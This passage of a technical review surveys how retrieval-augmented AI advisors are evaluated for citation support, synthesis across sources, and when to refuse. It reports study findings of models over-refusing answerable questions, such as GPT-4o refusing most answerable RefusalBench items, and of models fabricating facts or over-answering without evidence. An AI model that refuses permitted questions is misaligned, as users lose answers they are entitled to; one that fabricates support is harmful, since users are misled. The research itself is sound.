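The RAG track of the Text Retrieval Conference (TREC) comes closer. TREC is a yearly evaluation run by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology. In 2025, research groups received 105 broad requests, each a few sentences long, and returned answers of up to 400 words with citations. Assessors scored completeness against a list of "vital nuggets", the pieces of information a good answer must contain. Language models drafted the lists from relevant documents, and the assessors edited them. A nugget counted only if the answer stated it in full. The assessors judged citation support separately, with the partial-credit formulas above.

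Of the 20 systems whose completeness the assessors scored entirely by hand, the one with the highest citation recall (0.84) gave the least complete answers, stating 0.06 of the vital nuggets. Its name, "no-llm-refined", suggests that it selected text instead of composing it. The most complete system stated 0.39 of the vital nuggets and had a citation recall of 0.36. All four systems with citation recall above 0.5 were among the six least complete. The two scores cover different requests, 22 for completeness and 17 for citations.

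This pattern isn't a fixed trade-off, because answers with well-supported citations can also be fairly complete. A system called "nugget-generation" had a citation recall of 0.78 and a completeness of 0.38 when a language model checked the human-edited nuggets. The best completeness under that method was 0.50, and "no-llm-refined" scored 0.12. Several systems did poorly on both measures, including one that scored 0.09 on each.

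Upadhyay and colleagues also had GPT-OSS 120B, an open-weight OpenAI model, judge the citations. It ranked the systems much as the assessors did but gave higher scores, with the most complete system getting 0.50 instead of the assessors' 0.36. So a model judge may be good enough for choosing between two systems but still give a misleading estimate of how often either system's claims are supported.

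### The same question with and without the evidence

Completeness scores penalise answers that leave things out. They do not test whether an advisor stops answering when its evidence runs out. Ming, Purushwalkam and colleagues (2025), in *FaithEval*, built 4,900 problems around faulty documents, in three tasks:

- **Unanswerable** (2,400 problems): the text lacks the needed fact. One question asks whether more Dallas commuters used carpools or public transport in 2009, but the text gives the figures for 2015. The right reply is "unknown".
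- **Inconsistent** (1,500): two documents support different answers, such as two names for the tiger in *Life of Pi*. The right reply is "conflict".
- **Counterfactual** (1,000): the text contains false statements, for example that wood is magnetic. The right reply follows the text, so a faithful answer is factually wrong.

A model passes if its reply mentions the expected answer or, in the looser scoring, a phrase with a similar meaning. Spotting a conflict requires a model to compare documents, but a model gets no credit on any task for a conclusion that follows only from several documents together. Some of the original questions came from HotpotQA, which was designed to require such conclusions, but for the unanswerable and inconsistent tasks Ming and colleagues removed or contradicted the evidence. A model that always replied "unknown" would get full marks on the unanswerable task, no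 matter how many answerable questions it refused elsewhere.

Pairing each question with two contexts closes that loophole. Zhang, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Faithfulness in LLMs*, ask every question once with sufficient context and once with a nearly identical text from which they have removed or blurred a key fact. An LLM judge sorts each reply into correct, wrong or refusal. This gives four measures:

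- Over-answering = P(the model answers | insufficient context)
- Over-refusal = P(the model refuses | sufficient context)
- Leakage = P(the model gives the correct answer | insufficient context), a sign that it used its own knowledge
- Strict pairwise accuracy = P(the model answers correctly with sufficient context and refuses with insufficient context)

The last measure gives credit only when both replies in a pair are correct. A model that always answers, and is always right when it has the evidence, would average 50% across the two conditions but score 0% on pairs.

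Of the 39 open-weight models tested, 35 over-answered substantially more often than they over-refused. Each of the first three models below ranks first among the 39 on one measure.

| Model | Correct with sufficient context | Refuses with insufficient context | Strict pairwise accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6-27B, thinking mode | **81.4%** | 43.4% | 33.8% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 37.9% | **87.8%** | 32.4% |
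| Qwen3.5-9B, thinking mode | 78.4% | 82.7% | **64.4%** |
| Qwen3.6-27B, no thinking | 78.5% | 72.2% | 55.2% |

With its thinking mode on, Qwen3.6-27B does slightly better on questions with sufficient context but much worse on pairs, because it answers more than half of the questions for which it lacks evidence.

The benchmark is also relevant to synthesis because it includes 1,000 multi-hop questions, which require several facts. The insufficient version of each question replaces one of those facts with an irrelevant one. In 37 of the 39 models, over-answering was more common on these questions than on questions that depend on a single fact. For Google's Gemma-4-31B, the rates were 38.8% on multi-hop questions and 20.0% on single-fact questions. A model that has only some of the facts it needs may be more likely to guess the missing one, as an advisor with sources A and C might guess the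 pension rule.

Part of the difference could come from how Zhang and colleagues built the pairs. Two students checked the single-fact pairs by hand and kept only 762 of 1,000. Zhang and colleagues kept all 1,000 multi-hop pairs, so some of those texts may still contain enough to answer the question. Strict pairwise accuracy also measures only whether the final answer is right, so it would miss an unsupported statement in the reasoning.

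### Checking one passage at a time

All of these scores depend on what the verifier reads when it checks a claim. Many evaluations compare a claim with one passage at a time and accept it if any single passage supports it. With P as the retrieved passages and F as the user's own facts, the two possible tests are:

- Single-passage test: at least one passage p in P, together with F, entails the claim.
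- Joint test: all of P, together with F, entails the claim.

Some claims in the answer to the carer need only one source, while others need several. Source B and the carer's figures entail that £15 is deducted from the earnings, and source C and the carer's hours entail that the care is enough. But it takes both A and B to show that the remaining earnings are under the limit, and all three sources to show that the carer qualifies.

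| Answer | Single-passage test | Joint test |
|---|---|---|
| Lists the three rules | 3/3 = 100% | 3/3 = 100% |
| Draws the conclusion, in four claims | 2/4 = 50% | 4/4 = 100% |

Synthesis halved the faithfulness score on the single-passage test, although every claim in the answer is supported. Any claim that follows from one passage also follows from the whole set, so the single-passage score can never be higher than the whole-set score. The verifier also needs the user's figures, because without them it would have to reject every claim about this carer.

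This problem is especially severe in the TREC results, because the assessors checked each sentence only against the first document it cited. A sentence that correctly combines two documents will usually get partial credit at most. An answer in which every sentence got partial credit would have a citation recall of 0.5. The six most complete systems scored between 0.34 and 0.42, so some of their first citations must have supported no part of the sentences that cited them. A later citation may have supported those sentences well, or not at all. We therefore can't tell from the TREC scores whether more complete answers are less faithful.

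The experiment by Worledge and colleagues is better evidence. Full support was five points lower for entailed answers than for quoted ones, and single-passage checking doesn't explain the difference because raters judged all of a sentence's citations together. By that measure, synthesis slightly reduces how well citations support an answer.

Testing claims jointly requires verifiers that can reason across documents, and the usual test data may not show whether they can. RAGTruth, for instance, labels unsupported additions but not missing conclusions, so an answer that listed the carer's three rules without reaching a verdict would not be marked as having an error.

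Si and colleagues tested verifiers on claims from RAGTruth and from HoVer, whose claims need several reasoning steps. GPT-5.2's macro-F1 was 89.2 on RAGTruth and 82.9 on HoVer. MiniCheck, a small specialised verifier, fell further, from 86.9 to 74.9, while o3 scored about 81 on both. The two sets also differ in other ways, so the number of steps may not explain the whole gap. Still, a verifier that scores well on RAGTruth may fail on joint conclusions.

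Evaluators can run both tests on the same answers. If the verifier makes no errors, the difference between the two scores is the share of claims that follow only from several passages together. Those claims are worth checking by hand, because a verifier may accept a conclusion drawn from several passages even when one it depends on is missing.

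## Why combining sources strains grounding

Passages can together entail a conclusion that none of them entails alone. Cheng, Zhuang and colleagues (2025) illustrate this in *INTEGROUND* with "All men are mortal" and "Socrates is a man", which together entail that Socrates is mortal. They call the task of finding and checking such evidence integrative grounding.

The carer's "yes" is a conclusion of this kind, so it passes the joint test but fails the single-passage test. It no longer follows if any of the three sources is missing, so the value of a passage depends on which others are retrieved with it. Source B, on pension deductions, is useless to the carer without source A, and A is misleading without B. Many parts of a retrieval system don't account for this dependence because they score or judge passages one at a time. The model that writes the answer receives the passages together,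 but it can still fill a gap from memory, join facts wrongly or treat repetition as confirmation.

### Finding every passage

Suppose a search finds each of the three sources 90% of the time. If the three outcomes are independent, it finds all of them about 73% of the time (0.9³). For an answer that needs five sources, the figure is 59%. Independence is only a convenient assumption. Without it, the figure for three sources can range from 70%, if no two misses fall on the same question, to 90%, if the misses all fall on the same questions.

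A 0.9 chance of retrieval is probably too high for source B, whose page may not mention carers. If the search finds B only half the time, the chance of finding all three sources drops to 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.5, or about 41%.

In tests, searches score below 0.9 even on small collections. Cheng, Zhuang and colleagues found that the top five results contained, on average, between 58% and 80% of the needed snippets, depending on the dataset and search method. The pools averaged only 20 to 85 snippets per question, far fewer than a working advisor has to search. Some questions needed more than five snippets, which made a perfect score impossible.

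In *Scoring a Set, Not Summing Passage Scores*, Song and Lee (2026) use a stricter measure, perfect recall, which is the share of questions for which the search finds every needed passage. Of the retrieval measures they compared, it was the most strongly associated with correct answers. They also measure how indirect a question's evidence is by dividing the number of needed passages by the number directly connected to the question. The carer's question scores 3/2 = 1.5 because only two of its three needed passages, A and C, concern carer's allowance.

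Their remedy is to score whole sets of passages. The scorer is trained on the correct set alongside versions with a passage added, removed or replaced. It learns to prefer sets that contain more of the needed passages, and uses the amount of irrelevant material only to break ties. This order makes sense because a missing passage can break the reasoning, while an extra one usually does little harm. Thirty candidate passages form over a billion possible sets, so the system builds promising sets one passage at a time and rescores the whole set at each step.

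Song and Lee compared this method with a model that scores passages individually, using three collections of multi-step questions and two search engines. Set scoring led to more correct answers in all six comparisons, but only by 0.1 to 1.2 percentage points. Its relative advantage tended to grow as the evidence became more indirect. Combining the two methods beat taking the ten best single passages by 0.7 to 3.4 points. Qwen3-8B, a small open-weight model from 2025, wrote the answers, and even with better retrieval, at most 42% of them matched the reference answer exactly.

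Another approach is to search in steps. *BridgeRAG* (2026) scores each candidate passage in the second step against both the question and the passage found in the first. It argues that the question alone is the wrong basis for scoring, because what the system needs next depends on what it has just found.

A system can also find evidence by working backwards from a conclusion. Cheng, Zhuang and colleagues had language models write the premises that a statement would need, then searched for those premises. This found more of the evidence than a plain search in 10 of 16 combinations of dataset and search method. On claims from Wikipedia, it found less with all four search methods, so it is not dependable. The searches also started from a statement that already contained the answer, whereas an advisor has only the question.

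### Losing the linking passage

Filtering can undo a successful search. Many systems ask a language model to remove irrelevant passages before they write the answer, which should leave less material to misread. But the model may also remove a passage that links others, because such a passage often looks irrelevant on its own.

*Retrieval Augmented Generation Compositionality* (Levy, Shlomov and Choshen, October 2026) reports this in a comparison of about 450 configurations of retrieval systems. One design, built for maximum reliability, had a model label each passage as relevant, partially relevant or not relevant, and kept only the relevant ones. On multi-step questions, this step rejected 13 or 14 of 15 passages. If it rejected all of them, the system passed on a single fallback passage.

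In one example, a model was asked which part of Florida the guitarist Tom Denney's birthplace is in. The search found one passage saying that Denney came from Coral Springs and another placing Coral Springs in the southeast of the state. The filter labelled the first passage partially relevant because it did not say which part of Florida, and the second not relevant because it did not mention Denney. With only the first passage left, the model answered that Denney was born in Coral Springs, Florida. A lighter design that kept both passages gave the correct answer, the southeast.

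The incomplete answer scored 1.0 for faithfulness because its one passage supported everything in it. Readers therefore can't tell from a faithfulness score that a filter has removed half of the evidence. Across the study's configurations, retrieval quality and faithfulness were essentially uncorrelated (−0.01).

The example illustrates the mechanism well, but it is harder to establish how much usefulness is lost overall. Levy and colleagues report that 10.1% of the maximum-reliability design's answers matched the reference exactly, compared with 16.3% for a standard design without the filter. The two designs differed in several other ways, and the test had only a few dozen questions, so the gap is about three questions. In a separate comparison, 18.6% of answers matched exactly with the system's two quality checks on and 9.3% with both off, even though these checks can trigger the filter.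 That difference also comes from a handful of questions.

The benefit to faithfulness is also uncertain. The maximum-reliability design scored 0.916 and the standard design 0.739 when each used its own answer prompt. When GPT-5.1, the OpenAI model that wrote the study's answers, used the same prompt for both, the maximum-reliability design scored lower, at 0.687 compared with 0.758. The prompts may account for much of the original advantage.

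### Filling gaps from memory

When a needed passage is missing, a model may supply the missing fact itself and treat the conclusion as supported. Cheng, Zhuang and colleagues tested whether verifiers make this mistake. They assembled 1,625 statements, each with the set of snippets needed to support it, from four existing datasets:

| Dataset | Statements | Material | Average snippets needed |
|---|---|---|---|
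| EntailmentBank | 340 | Elementary science | 4.5 |
| WiCE | 285 | Wikipedia claims and the web pages they cite | 2.8 |
| HotpotQA | 500 | Multi-step questions about Wikipedia | 3.4 |
| MuSiQue | 500 | Multi-step questions composed from simpler ones | 3.4 |

For the last two datasets, a language model first turned each question and its answer into a statement. The verifiers then had to decide whether a set of snippets entailed the statement, under four conditions:

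- **Complete**: exactly the needed snippets.
- **Redundant**: the needed snippets plus irrelevant ones.
- **Incomplete**: only some of the needed snippets.
- **Uninformative**: a selection that includes irrelevant snippets and lacks at least one needed snippet.

The right verdict is "entailed" in the complete and redundant conditions and "not entailed" in the other two. Guessing would be right half the time.

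The study compared six general language models with two entailment models, smaller models trained specifically to judge whether one text follows from another. Each cell in the table gives the percentage of complete sets that the verifier correctly accepted, then the percentage of incomplete sets that it correctly rejected.

| Verifier | EntailmentBank | WiCE | HotpotQA | MuSiQue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
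| Entailment model (NLI-xlarge) | 87 / 79 | 55 / 96 | 82 / 90 | 48 / 95 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 97 / 27 | 83 / 49 | 88 / 69 | 59 / 85 |
| Claude 3 Sonnet | 100 / 17 | 83 / 67 | 87 / 65 | 48 / 87 |
| GPT-4o | 97 / 34 | 68 / 85 | 82 / 75 | 48 / 84 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 85 / 68 | 44 / 97 | 67 / 95 | 31 / 98 |

On elementary science, most language models accepted nearly every complete set but also most of the incomplete ones. Claude 3 Sonnet was right about only 17% of incomplete sets, far below chance. The entailment model rejected most incomplete sets on every dataset, but also almost half of the complete sets on WiCE and more than half on MuSiQue. An advisor that used it as a verifier would often reject sound conclusions, such as the carer's "yes".

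The pattern across datasets fits the explanation that models fill gaps with what they already know. They accepted incomplete sets most often in elementary science, where almost any model knows the missing facts. For example, given only the snippet that the northern hemisphere is a hemisphere of the earth, Claude 3 Sonnet and the small Llama 3.1 8B judged that it entailed the statement that the northern hemisphere has the most sunlight in summer. On MuSiQue, whose facts are more obscure, language models rejected most of the incomplete sets, but most models also rejected at least half of the complete ones.

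Some of the science errors are debatable. One of the three snippets supporting the sunlight statement is "A hemisphere of earth is a kind of place". Without it, the other two arguably still entail the statement, because anyone who understands the words knows that a hemisphere is a place. Accepting those two as sufficient would be correct under the definition of controlled inference used here. The 17% therefore probably exaggerates the problem, though cases like this are unlikely to account for all the errors.

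Claude 3.5 Sonnet behaved more like the entailment models than like the other language models, so the type of verifier does not fully explain the difference. Giving language models an entailment model's verdict made them better at spotting incomplete evidence but worse at accepting complete evidence. They seem to have become more cautious, with no clear improvement in reasoning across snippets. More elaborate prompts did not consistently help either.

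Irrelevant snippets reduced accuracy much less than missing ones did. Adding them to complete sets lowered the language models' accuracy by at most about seven points, although one entailment model lost 17 points on MuSiQue. This supports Song and Lee's decision to value completeness over excluding irrelevant snippets.

All the language models in this experiment date from 2024, so the percentages should not be applied to current systems. The tendency still seems to persist when newer models write answers. Zhang and colleagues' paired tests included some models from 2026, and almost all the models they tested over-answered more often on multi-step questions than on single-fact ones.

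### Inventing facts and misjoining them

Even with complete evidence, an answer can fail through fabrication, which adds a fact that the passages do not contain, or through faulty synthesis, which joins facts from the passages into a claim that they do not support. If the advisor tells the carer that pension contributions are fully deductible when no passage mentions pensions, it has fabricated a rule. If it has all three sources, compares £210 with £200 and concludes "no", its synthesis is faulty because it has skipped the step that connects the two figures.

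*Improving Contextual Faithfulness of Large Language Models via Retrieval Heads-Induced Optimization* (Huang, Feng and colleagues, 2025) gives an example that contains both errors. GPT-4o-mini used three documents to explain the difference between Russian Blue and British Blue cats. It wrote that British Blues typically have a single coat, which no document stated. It also wrote that British Blues may have yellow eyes or white patches, which count as flaws in show cats, but it took this from a document about Russian Blues.

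A faulty synthesis is harder to catch by looking up details. A reader who searches the documents for "yellow eyes" will find the phrase, but must read the surrounding text to learn which cat it describes.

Huang and colleagues examined 50 unfaithful answers from Llama-2-7B-Chat, a small model from 2023. The documents contained enough information to answer every question. They classed 40% of the answers as fabricated and 48% as partly faithful with the rest made up. Only 12% contradicted the documents, and they attribute these contradictions mostly to combining separate documents wrongly. The 12% may undercount faulty synthesis, because a badly joined claim can be unsupported without contradicting anything. The sample is also small. Current models fabricate less and reason better, so the balance between fabrication and contradiction may now be quite different.

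An experiment by Huang and colleagues suggests one reason a model may fabricate even when the evidence is in its prompt. Some attention heads, the units that make up a model's attention, specialise in copying information from the prompt. When the researchers switched off 100 of these heads in Llama-2-7B-Chat, the share of supported sentences fell from 80% to 36%, compared with 77% when they switched off 100 other heads. With the copying heads off, the model's mix of errors closely resembled its ordinary mistakes. If these heads miss a relevant passage, the model may fall back on memory even though the fact is in the prompt.

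Models made these errors even when Huang and colleagues told them to use only the supplied documents. The tests used five sets of questions that called for long answers. The MiniCheck verifier classified 82% of GPT-4o's sentences as supported on average, ranging from 69% on questions written by experts to 92% on ordinary web searches. Human annotators checked a smaller sample and judged 86.5% of the model's statements fully supported and another 8.1% partly supported. The human figures are probably more reliable, because MiniCheck is noticeably less accurate on claims that need several reasoning steps.

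### Repetition and conflict

The needed passages can also disagree. Suppose the search returns one current page that gives the £200 earnings limit and five older pages, copied from one another, that give £190. The advisor has six passages but only two independent sources, and most of the passages are out of date.

Entailment cannot show whether an answer is grounded when the retrieved passages contradict each other, because in standard logic any conclusion follows from a contradiction. Cheng, Zhuang and colleagues avoid this problem by requiring a consistent set of premises. But an advisor in actual use has to decide which passages to accept before it can draw a conclusion from them.

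In *Rational Synthesizers or Heuristic Followers?*, Naphade (January 2026) studied how models make such decisions. The study collected 1,635 contested yes/no questions and 15,058 web documents, about nine per question. For a sample of 200 questions, it recorded a model's initial answer and then added documents that all opposed that answer. In one condition the documents were distinct, and in the other they were paraphrases of a single document, which add no new evidence.

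In all four models tested, paraphrases reversed more of the initial answers (70% to 77%, depending on the model) than distinct documents did (63% to 68%). But when distinct documents changed an answer, it took fewer of them, 1.3 to 1.5 on average compared with 1.7 to 2.2 paraphrases, and the effect of repetition grew as copies accumulated.

Part of this result may come from the design. The average question had fewer than five documents on each side, but a language model can write any number of paraphrases, so the paraphrase condition may have given models more chances to change their answers. Even so, five paraphrases of one argument should persuade a careful reader about as much as one, and they clearly had more effect on these models.

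Visible disagreement reduced the effect. When models started with one document on each side, they changed their answers less often and gave less weight to repetition, although paraphrases still had more influence in some tests of smaller models. The models detected conflicts between documents about 90% of the time and correctly identified the side a document supported about 76% of the time. Order also had a small influence, with Llama 3.1 70B 3.5% more likely to keep its initial answer if the document supporting it came first.

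Asking a model which document mattered most is an unreliable check. Naphade removed documents one at a time to find which one most affected Llama 3.1 70B's answer. The model named that document on only 26% of 200 questions. Likewise, a citation in an answer may not identify the passage that determined the answer.

The models in this study date from 2024 and 2025, and the documents came without dates or web addresses. An advisor that can see that one page is newer and official might do better. Later work suggests the problem persists. *Copies Are Not Confirmations* (November 2026) reports that copied news stories mislead language models judging whether a claim is true. It also cites a 2026 finding that models prefer institutional sources, but that repeating a claim from a less credible source can reverse this preference.

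Naphade suggests removing duplicates, which is easy for identical copies but difficult for rewritten ones. *Copies Are Not Confirmations* found that embedding models rate rewrites of a report as only slightly more similar to it than independent reports of the same event. A filter based on similarity could therefore discard real confirmation along with the copies. Journalists' two-source rule avoids this by counting independent sources rather than the outlets that publish the story.

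### What a strict rule changes

A strict prompt should help most against gap-filling, because it tells the model not to supply missing facts from memory. Levy and colleagues ran a small test with 17 questions that the model's collection could not answer. The model declined 11 of them under a strict prompt and none under a softer one. The benefit depends on the model detecting the gap and following the rule. The verifiers that accepted incomplete evidence about the seasons apparently missed the gap.

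If the search misses a passage containing a rule, a permissive advisor might supply the rule from memory, rightly or wrongly. A strict advisor should leave the question open, so the user gets a less complete answer but not an invented rule. Strictness does not affect whether the search finds every passage.

A ban on outside knowledge does not teach a model to combine facts correctly. It can make faulty synthesis more likely if the model also applies the ban to arithmetic and other inference.

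The loss of linking passages gets worse when developers enforce strictness by filtering passages one at a time, or by rejecting any claim that no single passage supports. Telling the model to be strict does not by itself have this effect. A verifier that reads the passages together can in principle accept claims that depend on several of them, but judging by the entailment models, it may still reject many sound conclusions.

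Repetition is the least certain case. A strict rule does not specify how to count copies or choose between conflicting pages. It may also prevent a model trained on the current earnings limit from using that information to question five outdated pages. But if the model's training data is out of date, the same rule protects the user from it.

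## When the sources suffice and when to refuse

If a search misses source B, which covers pension deductions, the advisor can't answer the carer's question with a yes or no. To refuse when it should, the advisor must detect that information is missing, and its developer must decide how much doubt is acceptable.

### What makes a context sufficient

*Sufficient Context* (Joren, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) defines a set of retrieved passages as sufficient context for a question if and only if the question has a plausible answer given the information in them. A plausible answer is one of the right kind, such as a place when the question asks for a birthplace. The passages must also contain everything needed for a definitive answer, so they are insufficient if they are incomplete, inconclusive or contradictory.

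Relevance is weaker than sufficiency. Sources A and C are relevant to the carer's question because both are about carer's allowance, but they do not settle it. Testing for entailment requires a specific claim to check against the context. A, C and the carer's figures entail "you give enough care" but neither "you qualify" nor "you do not qualify". Testing for sufficiency does not require a proposed answer, so a system can do it before writing anything. The carer's context fails this test without B and passes with it, as long as no other conditions apply.

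A sufficient context can still be wrong, for example when an outdated source leads to a definite but false "no". Joren and colleagues deliberately allow this because an advisor in use has no reference answer to check against.

Their definition also allows more than controlled inference does. In one example, "Ali lives in Paris" doesn't establish Ali's country, because there is a Paris in Texas. They count the context as sufficient once it adds that Ali took a train from Paris to Marseille, which makes it almost certain that Ali lives in France. But that conclusion uses geography the passages don't state, and someone from Paris, Texas, could take the same train while visiting France. A developer who permits only controlled inference needs a stricter test.

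The researchers labelled questions in bulk by having Gemini 1.5 Pro, a Google model from 2024, judge whether the passages were sufficient. On 115 cases that people had labelled, it was right 93.0% of the time with one worked example in its prompt and 87.0% without one. With so few cases, its true accuracy could easily be five points higher or lower. An entailment model reached 82.6%, even though it had the correct answers to check against.

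FLAMe, a rater that is cheaper to run, reached 87.8%. It processes long contexts in chunks and labels the whole context sufficient if any one chunk is sufficient. Like a single-passage test, it can therefore reject evidence that is spread over several chunks.

### Correct answers from insufficient passages

Joren and colleagues then gave four models questions and passages from Musique and HotpotQA, whose questions take several steps to answer, and from FreshQA, which covers facts that change over time. Gemini labelled each question's passages as sufficient or insufficient context. Each cell gives the percentage of correct answers with sufficient context, then with insufficient context.

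| Model | FreshQA | Musique | HotpotQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 89 / 41 | 83 / 50 | 68 / 49 |
| GPT-4o | 89 / 44 | 83 / 61 | 72 / 60 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 73 / 33 | 74 / 40 | 67 / 38 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 28 / 7 | 23 / 10 | 64 / 38 |

The three larger models did not correctly answer 11–33% of the questions with sufficient context, so better retrieval alone would not have removed these failures. With insufficient context, they still answered 35–62% of questions correctly, according to the study's summary.

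Joren and colleagues think the model's memory explains most of these correct answers. Sometimes the context supplied part of the needed information and the model recalled the rest. For example, one context listed the actresses in a film but not their earlier television roles, which the model had to recall. Yes/no questions gave the model an even chance of guessing right, and some of the contexts labelled insufficient were probably sufficient.

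An advisor that refused whenever its context was insufficient would lose the correct answers it could have given in those cases. On Musique, the context was insufficient for 55.4% of questions. GPT-4o's results imply that it answered about 71% of all the questions correctly, and that refusing those with insufficient context would have cut this to 37%.

The loss was far smaller on the 115 human-labelled cases, which the researchers had chosen to depend on their documents. In the 52 cases with insufficient context, the models were right only 8% to 23% of the time. GPT-4o refused 32 of the 52, and refusing the other 20 as well would have removed 12 correct answers and 8 wrong ones. For Gemini 1.5 Pro, refusing every time would have removed 5 correct answers and 21 wrong ones.

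Under strict grounding, discarding these answers loses nothing, because the passages don't support them. If the developer also values correct answers from memory, the right choice depends on how much harm an error does.

### How sure an advisor should be

Suppose a correct answer scores 1, a wrong one −c and a refusal 0. If the advisor's chance of being right is p, answering has an expected score of

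p × 1 + (1 − p) × (−c) = p(1 + c) − c

Answering is better than refusing, which scores 0, when p is greater than c/(1 + c). If an error does as much harm as a correct answer does good, c is 1 and the advisor should answer when it is more than 50% likely to be right. If an error does four times as much harm, the threshold is 80%.

In the 52 cases above, 60% of GPT-4o's answers were right, so allowing them is worthwhile if c is below 1.5. Only 19% of Gemini's were right, so allowing those is worthwhile only if c is below about 0.24.

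A refusal can also leave the carer worse off, because they may have to phone a helpline, or may give up and miss out on the money. If a refusal scores −r, the advisor should answer when p(1 + c) − c is greater than −r, so the threshold falls to (c − r)/(1 + c). With c at 4 and r at 1, the threshold is 60% instead of 80%. If r is at least as large as c, refusing never scores better than answering.

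Researchers write the same rule in several ways. Kalai and colleagues propose stating a threshold t in a test's instructions and deducting t/(1 − t) points for each error, which is 3 points at 75% and 9 at 90%. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026) calls the threshold τ and awards 1 − τ for a correct answer and −τ for a wrong one. *Trust or Abstain?* (2026) sets c to 1 when scoring a retrieval system.

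Each threshold gives one point on a curve of error against coverage. To draw the curve, an evaluator ranks the questions by the system's confidence, lets it answer more and more of them, starting with those where its confidence is highest, and records the share of answers that are wrong at each step. The table shows an invented system that answers 100 questions. Its confidence is accurate, so, for example, it is right on 95% of the questions where its confidence is 0.95.

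| Lowest confidence answered | Coverage | Wrong among answered | Score if c = 1 | Score if c = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 40% | 5% | 36 | 30 |
| 0.85 | 60% | 8% | 50 | **35** |
| 0.65 | 80% | 15% | **56** | 20 |
| 0.30 | 100% | 26% | 48 | −30 |

The best scores match the formula's predictions. With a threshold of 0.5 the system should answer everything except the last group, and with 0.8 it should answer only the top two. A system that could not tell its good answers from its bad ones would have a flat curve, with 26% wrong at any coverage. The curve also makes comparisons between advisors fairer, because an advisor with fewer errors may have better judgement or may just refuse more.

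Joren and colleagues' method, selective generation, aims to improve this curve by combining the sufficiency label from FLAMe with the model's own confidence. To measure confidence in open models, the researchers sampled 20 answers to each question and had the model judge repeatedly whether they were correct. They asked commercial models for the two most likely answers and their probabilities. Logistic regression, a simple statistical model, then uses the two signals to predict whether an answer is a hallucination, and the system refuses if the risk is above a chosen cut-off. Commercial filters also use cut-offs, though not necessarily on these signals.

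Among the questions the model answered, the method raised the share answered correctly by 2–10% compared with using confidence alone. The gain was more than 10% for Gemma on HotpotQA at low coverage and more than 5% for Gemini at about 70% coverage. The sufficiency label brought no gain for Gemma on Musique. Sufficiency seems to work better as one signal among several than as a strict requirement for answering.

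Writing the threshold into the prompt is simpler but unreliable. Moon (2026), in *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, tested 12 versions of small open models on trivia questions without documents. At a stated threshold of 75%, adding an instruction to reply with only an answer or "I abstain" raised refusals from 20% to 91%. But with that instruction in place, raising the threshold from 50% to 90% lowered the refusal rate by 0.8 percentage points, so the models were responding to the offer of a refusal and not to the number. The threshold had little effect even when Moon gave the models the probability that their answer was correct.

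Larger models do somewhat better. According to Moon, four frontier models in a later case study by Kalai and colleagues refused more often as the threshold rose, but at thresholds of 75% and 90% they still scored below a model that always refuses.

Software outside the model can apply the threshold instead, which guarantees that a stricter setting never increases coverage, but the software still needs accurate confidence estimates. When Moon calibrated the estimates on one set of trivia questions and used them on another, the result at 75% was worse than simply offering "I abstain" as an option. A developer should therefore calibrate on questions like those the advisor will receive.

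### Six reasons to refuse

Passages can fail in ways other than leaving something out. *RefusalBench* (Muhamed, Ribeiro and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes six kinds of defect. The table adapts them to the carer, with suggested replies that are more helpful than a bare refusal.

| Defect | Example | Possible reply |
|---|---|---|
| Ambiguity | A passage names two benefits, then gives a limit for "the allowance" | Give the result under each reading |
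| Contradiction | One page gives a £200 limit and another gives £190 | Show both figures and their dates |
| Missing information | No passage lists the deductions | Answer the part about hours |
| False premise | "Why is there no earnings limit?" | Explain that there is one |
| Wrong level of detail | The carer asks for carers' average pay, but the passages give two people's wages | Give the two wages and explain the gap |
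| Opinion or prediction sought from facts | "Should I work less?" | Set out how working less affects the claim |

Each defect has three intensities. The model should still answer at low intensity, where the flaw is slight, and refuse at medium and high intensity. The researchers began with questions that the leading models had answered well, so failures on the flawed versions should come from the added flaw. Language models created these versions by following 176 strategies for altering a question or its passages, and a version entered the benchmark only if every model acting as a checker approved it. The final benchmark has 1,600 single-document cases and 1,506 multi-document cases. An expert reviewed 180 cases from each set and approved 93.1% of the single-document cases and 88.3% of the multi-document cases.

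Muhamed and colleagues tested over 30 models. They counted a refusal as correct only if the model also named the right defect. Claude 4 Sonnet had the highest refusal accuracy on single documents, at 73.0%, but fell to 36.1% on several documents. DeepSeek-R1 had the highest accuracy on several documents, at 47.4%.

A single error rate can be misleading. On single documents, GPT-4o missed only 4.3% of the refusals it should have made, but it also refused more than 60% of the answerable questions. Models that missed fewer refusals tended to refuse more answerable questions (r = −0.78). One would expect this pattern if models differed mainly in how cautious they were, and less in how well they recognised defects.

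The 47.4% figure understates how often models refused when they should have, because a model that refuses but gives the wrong reason has still avoided a false answer. A wrong reason may still send users looking for a document that wouldn't help. Models often used "missing information" as a catch-all, and they almost never recognised the wrong level of detail. The 60% figure comes from questions with a deliberate slight flaw, and the prompt listed codes for refusing, so ordinary questions might have produced fewer refusals.

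Giving Claude 4 Sonnet up to 4,096 extra tokens for reasoning improved its refusal accuracy by less than one percentage point, and larger models were not consistently better at refusing. The models' reported confidence also did not provide the p that the decision rule needs, because it was at the maximum for more than 73% of their responses, although only 40% to 69% were right.

A passage can also contain an error that the text itself does not reveal. Setiawan (2026), in *Prompt-Based Abstention Fails Under Misleading Context*, replaced the correct answer in a passage with a plausible wrong one, such as one singer's name with another's. Three small models were told to abstain if the context was insufficient. They answered at most 3% of questions when the evidence was missing. When it was false, they answered 41.6%, and 63% of those answers repeated the planted error.

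Setiawan counts every such answer as a failure, but the altered passage was sufficient by Joren and colleagues' definition, and in a sense the models followed the prompt, which told them to use only the context. Having the models refuse when the passage contradicted what they confidently remembered cut the rate of such answers to 13.3%, but it also discarded many correct answers. A sufficiency check can't detect a false document, so an advisor needs some other source of knowledge to do that.

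### From blanket refusal to too little

In 2024, Song, Sim and colleagues found in *Measuring and Enhancing Trustworthiness of LLMs in RAG through Grounded Attributions* that a refusal instruction could make a small model refuse almost every question. They gave models five documents per question. On ASQA, a set of questions with long answers, the documents were adequate for 64% of questions. Llama 3 8B answered 89.7% of the questions under the default prompt and 1.5% with a refusal instruction.

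The larger commercial models of the time did not collapse in this way. The share of questions GPT-4 answered fell from 92.7% to 86.8%, and GPT-3.5's share fell from 94.4% to 71.2%. Both models became better at choosing which questions to answer.

Song and colleagues introduced a measure, Trust-Score, that penalises both extremes. It is the average of three scores out of 100:

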